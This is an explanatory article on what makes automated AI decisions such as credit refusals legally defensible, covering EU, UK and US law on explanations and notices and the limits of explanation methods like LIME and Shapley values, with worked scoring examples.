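# What makes an AI decision legally defensible: explanation, consistency, fairness, human review and records

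## What does it mean to defend an AI decision?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a policy or a benefit. The system takes data about a person and returns a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The organisation then acts on that output, sometimes without staff involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives two typical cases: a scoring model that refuses a loan within minutes, and fraud software that deactivates a driver's account.

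An AI decision is legally defensible if the organisation that made it can justify it with evidence when a person who lost out, a regulator or a court challenges it. This is a practical description. The legal tests that courts and regulators apply are narrower and differ by country, sector and type of claim.

The decision maker is the organisation that uses the system to decide about someone. It is usually the "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, it is the "deployer". The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the system, usually the "provider" under the AI Act. The person affected is the applicant, claimant or worker the decision is about.

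### The parts of a decision

Suppose a bank refuses a loan. A model used the applicant's income and payment history to calculate a credit score of 580, and the bank's credit committee has adopted a policy of refusing anyone below 600, which a loan officer can override. This decision has five parts: facts about the person, the model's output, a threshold or other rule, a person or body with authority, and an outcome. Any one of them can be wrong even if the other four are sound.

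The facts are the easiest part to attack, because the applicant often knows them better than the bank does. A debt the applicant paid off years ago may still show as open. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, entitles people to instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data after an adverse decision. The right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Under that law the applicant could get the record of the debt corrected, but would have to challenge the score of 580 some other way.

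Challenging an AI decision means attacking the model, for instance by arguing that it predicts badly for people in the applicant's position. The decision maker and the vendor hold most of the evidence. In December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score bought from outside can itself count as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Rijo points out that the ruling brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

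People at the bank, not the model, chose the threshold of 600. If they had set it at 570, the applicant would have got the loan with the same score. Someone challenging the decision can argue that the bank misapplied its threshold, or that the threshold excludes one group more than another without good reason. The bank will find it hard to blame the vendor for either problem.

A challenge to authority is about who made the decision. For example, a loan officer may have had no real power to depart from the score, or a benefits agency may have left to software a judgment that the statute reserves for an official. People can also challenge outcomes other than a flat refusal. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome includes a price or terms materially worse than those for "similarly situated consumers", if the difference is likely to limit access to the service.

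Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome of a decision, but less often record who applied which rule, to what material and with what limits. Later readers then take the result to mean more than it did. Brandes's examples are dataset items, images and registry entries, but loans have the same problem, since readers can easily take "declined under our current policy" to mean "not creditworthy".

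### Where a challenge can go

A decision maker has to show different things depending on who challenges the decision. In an internal complaint, a person asks the organisation to reconsider its decision. This route allows the broadest grounds for challenge, because the complainant doesn't have to prove that the organisation broke the law. A mistaken fact or an overlooked hardship may be enough. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, a person who suffers an adverse outcome may request human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The obvious weakness is that the organisation judges its own case. Its reply also becomes evidence, and a careless reply can hurt the organisation later.

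A regulator asks whether the organisation followed the rules, often across many decisions at once. It may order changes or impose a fine, but the individual may still receive nothing. Rijo connects an €825 million fine against Uber with automated decisions. Regulators' powers vary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, to demand access to certain AI systems and explanations of them, and to make operators retain documents. According to the law firm Cooley, however, national authorities keep the main role for financial institutions. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new act. If a violation appears curable, the attorney general must first send a notice and allow 60 days to correct it, unless the organisation violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

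In judicial review, a court checks whether a public body, such as a benefits agency, stayed within its powers, followed a proper procedure and gave adequate reasons. The court does not ask whether it would have granted the benefit itself. Brandes quotes the Supreme Court's 2020 restatement of the US federal rule, which confines review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. For EU institutions, the Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. A claimant can therefore win and still be refused when the body decides again with proper reasons.

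In a private lawsuit, such as a discrimination claim, the court decides whether the defendant broke a duty it owed to the claimant and, if so, what the defendant must pay or do. An act of the Colorado General Assembly created no new right to sue over a missing notice or review, but it left existing discrimination claims in place. In those claims, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the vendor and how much with the decision maker. The act generally voids contract clauses that shift liability for one party's own discrimination onto the other.

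### A compliant system and a defensible decision

Much AI regulation covers systems rather than individual decisions. The EU AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to a "high-risk system". For most of the decisions discussed here, that means an AI system used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring. A bank can meet all these duties and still wrongly refuse a loan because somebody typed in the wrong income. It can also forget to give a required notice about a loan it was right to refuse.

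The Colorado General Assembly specified in the statute that compliance with the act "is not a defense" to a breach of any other law. Using an automated system does not excuse a breach either. A vendor's certificate or a clean audit is therefore useful background, but the decision maker still has to show what happened in the challenged case.

In that one case it may have to give both an explanation and a justification. An explanation describes how the decision came about, and a justification gives reasons why it is acceptable under the rules that govern it. Brandes takes this distinction from earlier research on algorithmic decisions and applies it to the parts of a decision: the evidence explains how the result arose, and the rule and the authority justify it. In the loan example, "two missed payments brought your score down to 580" is an explanation. To justify the refusal, the bank must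 add that its policy excludes scores below 600, that the people who set the policy had the power to do so, and that the law allows a lender to use missed payments this way.

Explanation and justification can exist without each other. A lender that writes "we refused you because of your religion" has explained its decision but admitted to discrimination. The opposite case, in which an organisation gives respectable reasons that played no part in its decision, is harder to detect. US courts call this "post hoc rationalization". Brandes also cites a warning by the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe that public bodies in England may justify automated decisions after the fact. A record made at the time gives some protection against this, but it can be false, and even a truthful and complete record does not make the decision right.

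### Five questions

People who prepare organisations for such challenges commonly group the evidence under five qualities, each addressing a question that a challenger is likely to ask. A usable explanation shows why the decision had this result. Consistency concerns whether a similar case would have the same result, and fairness concerns whether the decision maker treated different groups lawfully. Evidence of human oversight shows who exercised judgment. Finally, records that others can check provide proof of the other four.

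Practitioners group these five elements together, but no statute makes them a single test, and a decision maker that satisfies one law may address only some of them. Colorado's act, for example, requires decision makers to describe an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, provide human review on request, and keep compliance records for at least three years. It leaves discrimination between groups to other statutes. It also contains no general duty to decide like cases alike, and mentions similarly situated consumers only in its definition of an adverse outcome.

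How much each quality matters also depends on the type of legal challenge. In judicial review, the stated reasons and the record usually matter most. A discrimination suit may depend on statistics for whole groups, which a good explanation of one refusal will not rebut.

### Which laws apply, and from when

Some of the relevant law is decades old and some has yet to start. These are the main dates.

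| Law | Applies from | Decisions it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | 25 May 2018 | Decisions that use personal data, with special limits on solely automated ones |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Hiring, education, credit, public benefits and others |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | AI safety components in products such as medical devices |
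| US federal credit and anti-discrimination law | Already in force | Lending, employment, housing and others, with or without AI |
| California rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions in which technology replaces human judgment |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Consequential decisions that an AI output materially influences |

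A solely automated decision is one made without meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions. The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules in February 2026. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

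The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards that vendors need to show compliance were late. A system put on the market before the new date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a credit model from 2025 could stay outside them for years.

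Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. This deadline appears in the paragraph on systems already in use, although Cooley presents it as a special deadline for public-sector systems in general. A benefits agency that buys a new system in 2028 would therefore be unwise to rely on it.

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties. Article 86, which gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, is in another chapter, so going by the wording, it has applied since August 2026. It is less clear how the right can work before the classification rules apply.

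In the United States, many of the legal requirements for AI decisions come from older federal laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, forbid discrimination in lending and require lenders to notify applicants they turn down. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires additional notices if the lender used a credit report. Neither act makes an exception for AI. Colorado will accept a federal credit notice in place of its own if it also contains what the state requires.

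*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's and Colorado's rules, which start on the same day but cover different businesses and decisions. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only where the technology makes the decision without human involvement. Colorado has no size threshold, and its rules apply even if a person makes the final decision, provided the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Colorado also covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules leave out.

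Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement was signed in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then, and an interim draft of 6 October kept that start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objects that such a statement is not binding.

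A court order gives businesses more than that. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the earlier law, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. An order of 27 April, listed in the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from even investigating some violations of the earlier law or of any replacement from the same legislative session. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the final rules to make that request, and according to the docket, it had not done so by mid-November. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so its duties will probably begin on 1 January with no one able to enforce them. Read literally, the order also means that the attorney general can never investigate violations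 from that period, even if xAI loses. The order does not affect discrimination suits by individuals.

Congress could still override both states' AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do this.

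## What must the person affected be told?

A loan applicant can't dispute a wrongly recorded debt without knowing that it counted against them. In the EU, the person affected usually has to ask for an individual explanation. US lenders must give their reasons, or offer to give them, without being asked. The required content also differs. In the EU, much of the detail comes from a dispute over a phone contract.

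### A contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified in court documents as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to know that they are subject to solely automated decision-making, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which could hardly explain a refusal. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the bureau had broken Article 15(1)(h). The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the bureau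 had done enough, even though the bureau had provided no further information since the ruling.

CK sued again, and the Administrative Court of Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the bureau had to give her. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the bureau to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure, whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, and what happens if the material contains trade secrets or other people's data.

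### Why a formula is not enough

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The GDPR lets people contest a solely automated decision and give their own view, and the court reasoned that these rights are of little use to someone who doesn't understand the reasons for the decision. It therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result in the individual case.

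Because of the word "actually", the bureau has to explain the profile behind CK's refusal, including why it differed from the favourable score that CK received.

A controller does not fulfil this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller must explain the system even if it is complicated. For the same reason, CK cannot necessarily demand the full algorithm. The Court of Justice relied on earlier guidance from European data protection authorities for this point. The judgment does not stop a controller from adding the formula to a readable explanation.

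For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, for example "with one missed payment instead of two, you would have got the contract". This is a counterfactual explanation. The judges left the assessment to the Vienna court, so a controller may choose another form. A bare list of inputs would be risky, however, because people must be able to understand which of their data the system used "and how they have been used", according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment.

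### When the controller claims a trade secret

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can qualify. Under the judgment, a controller that invokes a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the material includes other people's personal data.

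An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because a member state cannot decide in advance whether the right of access or the trade secret should prevail.

The procedure only partly answers the Vienna court's worry that a controller could give a false explanation. CK can check her own data under a separate part of Article 15. But to test whether the explanation matches the system, she might need other people's scores. If the court decides not to show her those scores, she would depend on the court to make the comparison.

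### What happened next in Austria

The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so CK's own case went back to the court in Vienna. Within two weeks the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit bureaus' trade association. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that each answer must deal with the individual case, and that violations could lead to fines.

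In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the credit bureau had denied making automated decisions. It also claimed trade secrets, but did not specify them or submit the material, even though the court asked repeatedly. The bureau had said it had no scores for this person, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

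The Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025), a decision of 25 September 2025, dealt with an explanation that was too vague. An energy supplier had welcomed a new customer by email and, within a minute, refused them for poor credit. Its software had requested a "RiskIndicator", a score that rises with risk, from the credit bureau KSV1870. The customer said the score was 403, and a letter from the supplier suggested that it refused everyone at 400 or above.

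The credit bureau had sent the customer a list of variables and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) found that this explained nothing, because those are the only possible effects. The bureau had also said that payment problems harm a person's credit and that owning property helps, which the authority dismissed as obvious to anyone. The customer could not tell from this reply whether the data were correct, or use it to argue against the result.

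The authority ordered both companies to explain within four weeks which data and statistical principles produced the score. They also had to set out, in terms an average person can understand, how much each input mattered, how it affected the result, and what the score could mean for a contract. The supplier, which had mostly referred the customer to the bureau's information, had to give its own explanation even though the authority found its automated refusals lawful. noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the customer, reported that the authority also barred the bureau from running such credit checks on the customer without consent.

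In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, confirmed a limit on who can use the right. A mail-order company had looked up a person's credit score in 2019. A lower court held that the credit bureau had to explain the score, because a poor one could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this ruling because the lower court had not first established that the company made an actual decision about the person, that the score played a decisive part in that decision, and that the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect.

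This follows the wording of the GDPR, but it can leave people in a difficult position, because a shop that quietly removes the option to pay by invoice may never mention a score. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court judgment, is more helpful to claimants. If a company pays for a bureau's services, the court presumes that the score decisively influenced the company's decision, unless the evidence shows otherwise.

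### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

If a loan officer meaningfully reviews the score alongside other documents and then refuses the loan, Article 15(1)(h) may not help the applicant, because the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many such cases. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. It excludes one listed use, critical infrastructure such as power supply.

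Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. For the loan, the main elements would include the threshold of 600 and the officer's reasons for following the score, so the explanation would cover more than the model.

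It may entitle the applicant to less information about the model itself. A bank could argue that it has described the system's "role" by saying that the score was one of four things the officer considered. The wording leaves open how far the bank must also explain where the 580 came from. Article 15(1)(h), as the Court of Justice reads it, clearly requires that explanation.

An Article 86 claim is against the deployer that took the decision, but a phone operator that buys a score from a bureau may know little about how the bureau calculated it. The operator could even argue that the bureau is the one using the AI system. Under the GDPR, by contrast, CK could go directly to the bureau.

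Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR. EU or national law may make exceptions to Article 86. It probably gives no right when a decision does not involve an AI system, such as a refusal based on a simple points table that people wrote by hand.

### The adverse action notice in US credit law

Under Regulation B, a US lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days.

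The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its internal policy or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But it doesn't have to say how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

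Machine learning makes this harder, because a model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that the lender cannot easily trace. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if this prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's sample forms contain a checklist of common reasons, and under a second circular, 2023-03, lenders could not tick the nearest one if it did not reflect the real reason. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably have been too vague.

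The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the regulator reasoned that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the commentary. A lender that cannot identify its principal reasons still breaks the rule, although it no longer has a current circular on AI to consult.

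The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to state specific reasons, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* names the same three. The rule removes disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

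### Reasons from public bodies

Under English law, many statutes require public bodies to give reasons for particular decisions, and courts sometimes require reasons as a matter of fairness, but there is no general duty to give them. In the United States, people who stand to lose a public benefit generally have a constitutional right to adequate notice.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a US federal appeals court applied this right to a formula that Idaho used to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell, the notices gave the new amounts without adequately explaining the reductions. The court upheld an order blocking the cuts while the case continued, because the claimants were likely to succeed in their challenge to the notices. Someone who receives only a new figure can't tell whether to dispute the assessment of their needs, the arithmetic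 or the policy.

### One refusal, three notices

In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, published guidance that divides explanations into six types. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for the outcome, a data explanation covers the information used, and a responsibility explanation identifies who is in charge and whom to contact for a review. The other three cover fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact. The guidance is not law, but UK law does entitle people to information about significant decisions made solely by automated means, and to a chance to contest them. UK courts may take the judgment in CK's case into account but don't have to follow it.

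The first three types are the most useful for a refused loan. Suppose the bank's system starts at 540 points and adds 0.05 points for each euro of monthly income. It subtracts 15 points for each missed payment and 40 for each open debt. The applicant earns €2,200 a month and has two missed payments and one open debt, which gives 540 + 110 − 30 − 40 = 580. The bank automatically refuses anyone below 600.

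A notice that is too vague might read:

> Thank you for your application. Unfortunately, your credit score does not currently meet our lending criteria. Our automated system uses many factors, which can raise or lower your score.

This one is too technical:

> The score is S = 540 + 0.05·x1 − 15·x2 − 40·x3. For x = (2200, 2, 1), S is 580, which is below the threshold of 600, so the decision is REJECT.

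An adequate notice could look like this:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €5,000. An automated system gave you a credit score of 580, and we refuse applications with a score below 600. No member of staff took part in the decision. The system used your monthly income of €2,200, two missed card payments in March and June, and a debt of €900 to a furniture shop that your credit report lists as unpaid. The debt lowered your score by 40 points and the missed payments by 30. Without the debt, your score would have been 620 and we would have approved the loan. If any of this is wrong, or if you want us to consider something else, please contact our lending team. A loan officer who can change the decision will look at your case.

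| Requirement | Too vague | Too technical | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Reveals the automation but misses the data and their effect | Contains the logic but is not intelligible | Meets it |
| Article 86 AI Act, if an AI system produced the score and a loan officer decided | Misses the main elements of the decision | Misses the "clear" explanation | Meets it if the bank adds what the officer considered |
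| Regulation B, for a US loan | Misses it, since a low score is not a sufficient reason | Misses it, since the reasons are not reasonably understandable | Meets the duty to give reasons |
| Reasons from a public body, for a similar benefit refusal | Misses it | Misses it | Meets it if the body adds the legal rule it applied |

The technical notice is correct. Its main fault is that it doesn't identify x3 as an unpaid debt. Real scoring models are rarely this simple, but a formula this short might be acceptable even in the EU if its variables were labelled, because the Court of Justice rejected only the mere communication of a "complex" formula.

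For a US loan, the lender could replace the second paragraph of the adequate notice with "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", a reason from the regulator's sample form. This would satisfy Regulation B if it were true and the notice left out no other principal reason. The lender would also have to add standard text about discrimination law and, if it used a credit report, details of the bureau that supplied it. The same reason would probably be inadequate in Austria, where the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) gave no weight to the information that payment problems lower a score.

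The bank might object that the figure of 40 points reveals a trade secret. If so, the sentence about what would have happened without the debt helps the applicant almost as much and discloses less. An applicant who paid the furniture shop years ago knows to send the bank proof of payment. The notice doesn't show that 600 is a reasonable threshold, or that an unpaid debt should count for more than two missed payments.

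### Are such explanations worth having?

In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which individual rights to information can look like a remedy even though most people lack the time and expertise to use them. The organisation also writes its own explanation and has an incentive to say little. The Austrian cases support this criticism. One bureau sent CK a score that contradicted the refusal, and another told its customer that a variable could have any of the three possible effects.

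Defenders of these rights can reply that the law treats an empty explanation as a breach in itself. The Datenschutzbehörde rejected the list of variables and described in its order what had to replace it. An explanation can also be useful without satisfying the person who receives it, as long as it gives them something specific to dispute. The energy customer got the bureau to recalculate the score by hand, and the new score was better. But the customer did this by threatening to sue over wrong data, without having received a proper explanation.

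The reply is a convincing reading of the law, but it describes less well what most people can expect. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still in court in 2025 over what it required. The contract at stake was worth €10 a month, and few people would litigate that long over it. An authority that checks a bureau's standard response can do more for most people, because the bureau sends much the same text to everyone who asks.

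## Can an explanation method show that a decision was correct?

The notice about the unpaid furniture debt was easy to write because the bank's formula had only three inputs. With a larger model, a lender needs separate software to find out which inputs mattered. The best-known methods are counterfactuals, LIME, Shapley values and anchors. All four feed altered data into the trained model and record how its output changes.

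A formula short enough to check by hand shows what each method can reveal. Suppose a lender calculates

> score = 400 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio

where income is in thousands of euros a year and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on repaying debts. The pass mark is 350. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 50 scores 400 + 80 − 150 = 330, so the lender refuses.

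### Four explanations of one refusal

Software finds a counterfactual explanation, like the notice's sentence about what would have happened without the debt, by trying altered versions of the applicant's details and picking one that passes and is close to the original. The applicant would have scored exactly 350 with an income of 50, or 351 with a debt ratio of 43. An income of 45 and a debt ratio of 46 would also have been enough. Somebody has to choose how to compare €10,000 of income with seven percentage points of debt before the software can pick the closest of these.

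LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each input affects the model's output for applicants similar to the real one. It generates many imaginary applicants with slightly different incomes and debt ratios and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the applicants most like the real one. Here it would recover the lender's own figures, +2 for each extra thousand euros and −3 for each extra percentage point of debt. If the model were curved, the figures would hold only for applicants close to this one.

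Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. An average applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 30 scores 410, which is 80 points more than our applicant. Replacing the average income with the applicant's changes the score by −20, and then replacing the debt ratio changes it by −60, so these are the Shapley values for income and debt.

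With this formula, the order of the replacements makes no difference. It would matter if the lender also deducted 30 points from anyone with an income below 45 and a debt ratio above 45. Whichever input came second would trigger the deduction, so income would account for −20 or −50, and debt for −90 or −60. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, here −35 for income and −75 for debt. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for input *j* out of *n* inputs:

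> φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

S is each set of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. The number of sets doubles with every additional input, so SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, often uses a sample of them.

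The choice of reference can change the reasons. Someone with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 50 barely passes. Compared with that person, our applicant falls 20 points short, all because of income. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who barely passed, so a lender could lawfully give different principal reasons for the same refusal.

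An anchor is a rule that is enough to keep the decision the same. To find one, the software proposes a condition, tries different values for the applicant's other details, and keeps the condition if the decision almost never changes. Under this formula, "debt ratio of at least 50 and income below 50" guarantees a refusal. If the software only tried incomes between 30 and 49, the debt condition would pass this test by itself.

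These explanations are all accurate. But suppose the lender recorded the debt ratio wrongly and the true figure is 40. The applicant should have scored 400 + 80 − 120 = 360 and passed. None of the four methods reveals this, because they all rely on the recorded data.

### What would show that the decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a more general argument about the limits of such methods. They study contestation, where a person challenges a decision as wrong, not recourse, where the person accepts it and changes their circumstances. They judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims. A lender, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. On this basis they distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

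| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true data justified approval at its chosen level of risk | Wrong input data, or conflicting results from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar data | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |
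| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar data, even if the decision is right | A LIME result that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |

A refusal can be based on an accurate estimate of risk and still be unjustified. If a lender refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%, it knows that many of them would have repaid.

Explanations describe what the model does, so people need some idea of what it should do before they can object. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, trained on a well-known dataset of 1,000 German loans. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This conflicts with the sensible rules of thumb that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not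 help. The explanation method LIME revealed a similar problem, that a larger loan amount improved the applicant's chances.

If both versions of the applicant deserve the same decision, the model got one of them wrong, but the mistake may have been approving 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344. An artificial example in the paper shows how. Each applicant has a true chance of repaying, *x*, between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone the model rates above 0.5. When *x* is below 0.5, the model mistakenly doubles it. An applicant at 0.2 is rated 0.4 and refused, while one at 0.26 is rated 0.52 and approved. The counterfactual reveals a real mistake, but the lender should have refused both applicants.

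A LIME result that points in the wrong direction proves even less. In the same example, the model's rating falls as *x* rises above 0.5, although the true chance keeps increasing. LIME would report this backwards slope for an applicant at 0.6, yet the model correctly approves everyone near that point.

Wrong input data are a stronger ground for challenging a refusal because they concern the applicant's own case. If the applicant proves that the debt ratio is 40, and the lender's formula then gives 360, the lender cannot defend the refusal without rejecting its own formula. Not every correction is enough, since a true debt ratio of 45 would have given 345, which is still a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

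Overruling evidence concerns facts the model never received. For example, an applicant's largest debt may end next month, which a formula based on current repayments cannot take into account. The lender may then have good reason to change its decision, even if it applied the formula correctly to accurate data. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision maker uses the evidence optimally. They also count predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person, as a ground for contesting a decision.

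### How well does the argument hold up?

The negative result about explanations assumes that the person's rules of thumb are correct, which favors explanations, but these rules are often wrong. For example, a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently despite their similar ages, and a very high income may go with unstable self-employment.

If a counterfactual conflicts with a correct rule that two people deserve the same decision, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong. This doesn't prove that the applicant was wrongly refused, but it gives a loan officer good reason to look at the file again. We can't estimate from the German example how often such conflicts occur, because the tree had been allowed to overfit and the example used the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual.

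The argument about anchors has a gap. If certain facts are sufficient for approval under a correct rule, and those facts apply to the applicant, then the refusal was wrong. The paper's counterexample avoids this conclusion by using an applicant whom the rule does not cover. The wider claim still holds, though, because if the rule did cover the applicant, it would be enough to show that the refusal was wrong, and the applicant wouldn't need the anchor. The theorems do not cover ordinary Shapley values. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same limits to apply to other methods, and the scoring example gives no reason to doubt this.

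The case for the stronger grounds also rests on assumptions. The proof about wrong data assumes that the model decides correctly once it has the right data, which an applicant may have no reason to believe. It works best against the lender, who can hardly rely on the model to refuse the application and then reject its decision on the corrected data. The proof about additional evidence concerns averages, and few lenders have a model that can calculate how much a debt ending next month should affect the decision, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

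Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want an accurate decision, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. A lender, for example, may find it cheaper to lose a good customer than to reopen thousands of files.

The framework also doesn't cover decisions that are accurate but unlawful. A tool that cannot show that a decision was correct may still reveal a forbidden reason for it. For example, if an explanation shows that a lender's model counted an applicant's religion against them, the applicant doesn't need to prove that they would have repaid the loan.

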